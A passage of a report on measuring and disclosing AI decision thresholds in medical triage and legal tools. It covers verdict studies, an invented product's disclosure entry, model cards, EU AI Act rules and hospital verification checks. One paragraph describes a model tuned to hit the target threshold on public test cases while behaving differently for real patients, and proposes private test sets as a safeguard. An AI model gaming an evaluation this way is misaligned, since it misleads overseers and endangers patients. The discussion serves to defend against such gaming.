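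Jeong and Lee's remedy is a second prompt that has the model argue for the defence before giving a verdict. On the second set of rewritten cases, this prompt cut an untuned Qwen model's wrongful convictions from 38.8% to 23.2% and raised its wrongful acquittals from 2.0% to 21.6%. They describe the effect as a shift in the decision boundary. With equal numbers of guilty and innocent defendants, the shift is worthwhile if a wrongful conviction is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Adding the same defence argument to the fine-tuned model made it acquit 99.6% of guilty defendants, so a prompt that works for a base model may not work for a tuned one.

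Lu and colleagues tried to avoid the selection bias in cases that reach trial. They collected 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors, who can drop a case because the evidence is insufficient, the conduct isn't criminal or punishment is unnecessary. Some selection bias remains, since prosecutors publish decisions to drop cases far less often than decisions to prosecute.

They also compared legal models with the general models they came from. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases found with the share of predictions that were right:

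| General model → legal model | Dropped cases | Prosecuted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → LawLLM-7B | 0.38 → 0.12 | 0.87 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct → LegalDelta | 0.39 → 0.35 | 0.76 → 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B (instruction-tuned) → LegalOne-R1-8B | 0.31 → 0.42 | 0.93 → 0.81 |

LawLLM got worse at recognising both prosecuted and dropped cases, which suggests that it became less able to tell them apart. LegalOne improved on dropped cases and got worse on prosecuted ones, which could mean that its threshold for prosecution rose. An F1 score can't confirm this because it merges the two error rates.

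The mix of outcomes in the training data can shift a legal model's decisions. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for each correct decision and varied the share of each outcome in the training cases. When 55% of the training cases had insufficient evidence, the model correctly identified 91% of such cases in the test set, up from 24% before training. But only 8% of its "insufficient evidence" answers were right, down from 64%. The model had mainly learned to give that answer more often. A firm that trains a privilege model on a set with extra privileged documents could find that it labels too many documents as privileged.

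None of these studies gave a fine-tuned legal model graded cases with known probabilities. The research on criminal verdicts also doesn't cover the advice clients are most likely to get, such as whether to settle or see a lawyer. Even studies of models as jurors mostly leave out specialised models. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested 20 general models on 500 contested cases but excluded legal models because most are small and trained on Chinese civil-law cases. A sensible first step would be to test Qwen3-8B and LegalOne-R1-8B on a ladder of graded cases, which could show whether LegalOne became more reluctant to prosecute or just reads the evidence differently.

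## Documenting and disclosing the threshold

A measured threshold is useful to others only if they know which decision it covers and how the tester measured it. A report that gives only "a threshold of 20%" doesn't show whether the figure applies to clots or heart attacks, to advice about tonight or this week, or to the actual risk or the model's estimate of it.

### What a complete entry contains

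The entry below is for an invented product, Larkfield Triage 2.1, which answers patients' messages for hospitals. Its developer fine-tuned it from an open model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether an adult with chest pain needs medical care tonight because of a possible clot in the lung |
| Actions | "Act" is any advice to get care tonight; "wait" is anything later |
| Version and settings | Version 2.1, standard system prompt, medium reasoning, no web search, prose answers |
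| Case set | Nine-case ladder with risks from 1% to 55%, in 24 wordings with five runs each (1,080 answers); starting risk from hospital records, multipliers from published studies |
| Threshold on actual risk | 20% (95% interval 17% to 23%) |
| If the starting risk is wrong | Threshold of 15% if the risk in case 1 is really 0.7%, or 26% if it is 1.4%, instead of 1% |
| Cost ratio | 4 (3.3 to 4.8) |
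| Threshold on the model's stated probability | 14% (12% to 16%), a cost ratio of 6.1 |
| Share of patients sent in | 5% at a risk of 5%, 18% at 10%, 50% at 20%, 73% at 30% |
| Consistency | The threshold predicts 86% of answers to new wordings; always predicting "wait" gets 72% |
| Response to a stated cost ratio | Told to use a ratio of 10, which means a threshold of 9%, the model moves only to 14% |
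| Change from the base model | Base model 12%, placebo fine-tune 13%; tuning multiplied the odds at the threshold by 1.8 (1.5 to 2.2), about half of it through lower stated probabilities |
| Groups | Messages in Spanish 29% (25% to 33%); patients two hours from a hospital 24% (21% to 27%); no clear difference between men and women |
| Measure again | After any change to the weights, prompt, tools or reasoning level, or if the routine short test gives an unexpected result |

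The entry includes the 14% threshold because an operator needs it to replace the model's advice with a cut-off on its stated probabilities.

The line about the starting risk is easy to leave out, but it allows for a wider range of thresholds (15% to 26%) than the 95% interval does.

A real entry should also state what the developer is doing about the higher threshold for messages in Spanish, and why the threshold is higher for patients who live far from a hospital.

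Each entry covers one decision, so a product that also advises on fevers and head injuries needs an entry for each. A developer who can't measure them all should start where a missed case does the most harm. If no threshold fits the model's advice, the developer should say so and give the share of "act" answers at each risk level.

### Versions for operators and patients

A hospital manager comparing products doesn't need the number of wordings or the placebo result. The manager needs to know who will be sent in and whether the hospital would agree:

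> When chest pain could mean a clot in the lung, this assistant recommends care tonight for about half of patients whose risk is 20%, and for 18 in 100 of those whose risk is 10%. It treats a missed clot as about four times as bad as a needless visit. If your clinicians would send in ten patients to find one clot, the assistant will send in too few unless you set your own cut-off. It is less cautious with messages in Spanish. We recommend testing it on your own cases first.

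The patient's version has two sentences:

> This assistant usually tells people with chest pain to get care tonight only if at least 1 in 5 people like them would have a blood clot in the lung. If it tells you to wait, you could still have a clot, so you need emergency help if you feel worse or find it hard to breathe.

The version for patients who write in Spanish would need "3 in 10" in its first sentence. A hospital that wouldn't want its patients to read either version should probably change the threshold.

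### Recording what an update changed

An entry describes one version of a model. To record what an update did, Ciaperoni and colleagues propose a "transition report", and they filled one in for the small Qwen2.5 model that they had tuned on bad medical advice. It has ten parts:

| Part | What their example records |
|---|---|
| 1. System identification | The original model, the tuned one, the type of training and the test prompts |
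| 2. Behavioural shift | Urgent-care recommendations fell from 29.0% to 10.8% |
| 3. Localisation | Among the model's 24 layers, the internal activity of the two versions differs most at layer 22 |
| 4. Contrastive signal | The word "mild" gained the most influence on the answers; training examples similar to a bad answer also advised delay |
| 5. Causal evidence and controls | The placebo result; copying the original model's layer-22 activity into the tuned model raised the rate to 22.6% |
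| 6. Actionable lever | Shifting the activity at layer 22 in one direction made the advice safer without retraining |
| 7. Traceability | Where to find the models, prompts, code and training settings |
| 8. Clarity and calibration | Which findings show a cause and which show only a correlation |
| 9. Open items | Nobody tested versions from partway through training, so the report can't say when the change began |
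| 10. Regulatory mapping | Which legal provisions the evidence might be relevant to |

A committee could use the report to hold back an update, and an investigator could use it later to explain a complaint. Ciaperoni and colleagues decided in advance to count a change of more than 10 percentage points as a shift. Setting the limit in advance is worth copying, because a developer who sets it after seeing the result can put it just above that result.

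Their example also shows why every part should use the same measure. After they copied in the original model's activity, the urgent-care rate recovered only about two-thirds of the way. Yet the repair looked complete when a language model judged the answers' safety, with an average score of 3.73 out of 5, slightly above the original model's 3.57. The report gives no urgent-care rate for the lever in part 6.

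When the format is used to report a threshold, part 2 should give both versions' thresholds on both scales, along with their AUROCs, because a fall in the urgent-care rate could have several causes. Parts 3 and 6 require access to the model's internals. A hospital that uses the model only through a vendor's service can still compare two versions on identical prompts, but it needs the vendor's help to get a placebo fine-tune. Ciaperoni and colleagues describe the format as a candidate standard that doesn't certify legal compliance.

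### What published documents report

Developers usually describe a model in a model card, a summary of its uses, test results and limits. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* compares each version of MedGemma with the Gemma 3 model of the same size. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the 27-billion-parameter text version scored 87.7% in a single attempt, while Gemma 3 scored 74.9%. Most of the other results are also accuracy or F1 scores. None of them separates missed cases from needless actions, and the card gives no decision threshold.

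MedGemma's model card says the model may be more sensitive than Gemma 3 to the exact wording of a prompt. Its threshold may therefore also vary more between wordings, which is a reason to measure it. The card lists "general medical harms" among the categories that Google tested for safety, but the summary of results names only the other three: child safety, content safety and representational harms.

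Google could reasonably argue that MedGemma is a starting point for developers, not a product for patients. In the model card, Google tells developers to validate the model for their own use, and the threshold will depend on what they build. But a developer who tunes MedGemma further still needs its original threshold for comparison. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Google Research and Google DeepMind, 2026), which covers a newer version, also reports the model's gains as accuracy and F1.

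Makers of consumer products have a weaker excuse for not disclosing the threshold, because people act on the products' advice directly. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. The company had physicians answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians compared these answers with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or referrals less often than older models and the physicians who wrote answers.

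The drop in missed referrals that OpenAI reports is encouraging, but it doesn't show where the model's threshold is. A model can miss fewer referrals by recognising emergencies better or by sending more people to a doctor, and the text of the announcement doesn't give the rate of needless referrals, which would distinguish the two. OpenAI also reports a 71% fall over two months in responses flagged for possible factual errors, but this is a separate issue from when the model recommends care.

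These results come from a later model and a different test, so they don't contradict the 52% under-triage rate that Ramaswamy and colleagues found in January 2026. The product has since changed again, and US users can now connect their medical records, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). A threshold measured on typed messages alone may not hold for a model that can also read a patient's history.

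Relativity, a legal software company, makes the privilege tool with the clearest published claim, aiR for Privilege. Relativity's *Prioritize documents for review* gives an estimated recall above 99%, meaning the tool flags more than 99% of privileged documents. Relativity warns that the tool will also flag many documents that aren't privileged, but describes precision, the share of flagged documents that are privileged, only as high, medium or low for different categories.

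Recall alone can't show how the tool weighs the two errors, but the design suggests a low threshold. A law firm can raise that threshold by checking fewer categories of documents. For example, one category contains documents that involve a lawyer but usually no legal advice, and a firm that releases these unchecked accepts a higher risk of disclosure to save review time.

Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes how one of the firm's attorneys used the tool on about 500,000 documents. The tool flagged broadly, as advertised, and the review cost about 75% less than the estimate for having people read everything. The attorney writes that the right amount of human checking depends partly on how much risk of accidental disclosure a firm will tolerate. That tolerance is effectively a threshold, but neither document gives a number for it.

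### What EU law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide AI systems classed as high-risk must supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, requires these instructions to include the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and known circumstances that could affect it. They must also cover performance for particular groups "when appropriate" and, "where applicable", the information a deployer needs to interpret the output.

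The article doesn't mention a decision threshold or a cost ratio. A provider could argue that accuracy figures are enough. A hospital could reply that nobody can interpret "you can wait until morning" without knowing roughly what risk threshold the model applies. The hospital has the better argument about what deployers need, but the wording allows both views. The instructions go to deployers, so even a generous reading wouldn't require disclosing the threshold to patients.

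None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products already covered by EU safety rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds that the regulation simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized companies and those slightly larger.

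A changed threshold could eventually also matter because a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system may have to repeat the assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Ciaperoni and colleagues note that the Act's definition of a substantial modification contains no numerical limit. They offer the 18-point fall they report in urgent-care advice as relevant evidence, but leave lawyers to decide whether it meets the definition.

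These rules are European, so a US hospital or law firm has to check the American rules on health software, medical devices and professional conduct separately. On professional conduct, Arnold & Porter's attorney thinks a supervising lawyer needs a working understanding of the tool and its limits, and remains responsible for the tool's privilege decisions. A lawyer would struggle to claim that understanding without some idea of how readily the tool releases a doubtful document.

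### Objections to disclosure

Yamin and colleagues argue that a single error rate can mislead. A model that follows instructions well can look unsafe because its default suits nobody, and one that follows them badly can look fine because its default happens to match the evaluator's preference. They recommend reporting the whole trade-off curve and testing whether the model reaches the settings people ask for. This is a good reason not to publish "20%" alone, so the Larkfield entry shows the share of patients sent in at several risks and how the model responds to a stated cost ratio. The threshold is still worth publishing, because an operator who never looks at it gets the default.

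Patients may also misread the number. Someone told to wait by an assistant with a 20% threshold might think they have a 20% chance of a clot. Most patients told to wait have a far lower chance, because 20% is near the top of the range for that group. In this report's first worked example, only 3.6% of the people told to wait had an emergency. A hospital can test the wording by asking a few dozen patients what they think their own risk is, and rewrite it if many answer "20%". Some patients will still misread the figure, but without one they may assume that "wait" means almost no risk, which is a more dangerous mistake.

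If the nine test cases are public, a developer could train a model to switch at 10% on those cases while it still switches at 25% for real patients. According to Google's model card, staff outside the development team run some of the company's safety tests, and the developers see the general findings but not the prompts. A testing body could take a similar precaution with ladders by publishing the method and a few sample cases but keeping the rest private. Tuning a model towards a target threshold is fine if the change carries over to patients. Operators can check this by testing the model on cases the developer has never seen.

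Liability is the hardest objection to answer. Larkfield's entry implies that about two-thirds of patients with a 15% risk of a clot will be told to wait. If one of them dies, the family's lawyer can use the entry to show that the developer knew this, so a developer might reasonably prefer not to document the threshold.

But every triage service turns some patients away at some level of risk. The family's expert could also run a ladder after the death and find the same threshold, and the developer would then have to defend a number nobody had chosen. A threshold that clinicians agreed on, with their reasons on record, may be easier to defend, depending on the court and the country. The objection is stronger against publishing the threshold than against telling operators in confidence, because a hospital can't supervise a threshold it doesn't know. Requiring every developer to disclose would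 also help, since no company would stand out for having measured its threshold.

### Checking a disclosed threshold

An operator shouldn't rely on the entry alone, because its patients and settings may differ from the developer's. It can check the entry on its own reviewed cases. Yamin and colleagues have published code that draws the trade-off curve from such cases and finds the best setting for a target cost ratio.

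Suppose a hospital is considering Larkfield. Before looking at any results, its clinicians agree on a cost ratio of 9, which means a threshold of 10%. The hospital then takes old messages about chest pain from patients whose records show whether they had a clot. It asks the assistant for a probability and, in a new session, for advice. To get enough close calls, it keeps 100 messages at each of four levels of stated probability:

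| Stated probability | Patients | Had a clot | "Act" answers expected from the entry | "Act" answers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 8% | 100 | 12 | 24 | 30 |
| 14% | 100 | 20 | 50 | 58 |
| 30% | 100 | 40 | 86 | 90 |

The assistant sent in 185 patients, compared with the 164 predicted from the entry. Anything from about 140 to 190 would fit, given the entry's interval and the chance variation in 400 answers, so the hospital has no reason to doubt the disclosed threshold. The outcomes also match the entry's two thresholds of 14% and 20%, since 20 in 100 patients with a stated probability of 14% had a clot.

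If the counts had been far outside that range, the hospital should first have checked that its version, prompt and reasoning level matched the developer's. If they did, the entry would not have described this hospital's patients, and it should have used its own figures.

An accurate entry doesn't make the product suitable. The hospital can compare the assistant's advice with simple cut-offs on its stated probabilities, counting each missed clot as nine needless visits:

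| Who goes to hospital | Missed clots | Needless visits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the assistant sends in | 23 | 131 | 338 |
| Everyone with a stated probability of 14% or more | 17 | 140 | 293 |
| Everyone with a stated probability of 8% or more | 5 | 228 | 273 |
| Everyone | 0 | 323 | 323 |

At this cost ratio, the assistant's own advice is the worst of the four options, partly because of its threshold and partly because patients close to the threshold get different advice by chance, which a fixed cut-off avoids. The hospital could use the assistant with a cut-off of 8% applied outside the model. Writing the cost ratio into the prompt would be simpler, but the entry shows that this moves the threshold only about halfway to where the hospital wants it.

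The totals make the choice between 8% and 14% look more certain than it is. The choice depends on the 12 clots among the 100 patients with a stated probability of 8%. If there had been 10, the two cut-offs would have tied. With only 100 patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 20%, so the hospital should review more cases with a stated probability of 8% before settling on a cut-off. It also can't use the totals to forecast its costs, because low-risk patients are far more common in everyday messages than in this sample. Before offering the assistant in Spanish, it needs to repeat the whole check with Spanish messages.

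A law firm can check a vendor's recall in a similar way, but it needs a large sample. Suppose that 25,000 of a firm's 500,000 documents are privileged and the tool flags 75,000. With a recall of 99%, the tool would miss 250 privileged documents among the 425,000 it didn't flag, or one in 1,700. Relativity advises reviewing a sample of the unflagged documents but gives no sample size. If the firm reads 1,000 at random and finds none that are privileged, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean about 1,275 missed documents and a recall of 95%. To support the 99% claim with the same confidence, the firm would have to read about 5,100 unflagged documents and find none that are privileged.
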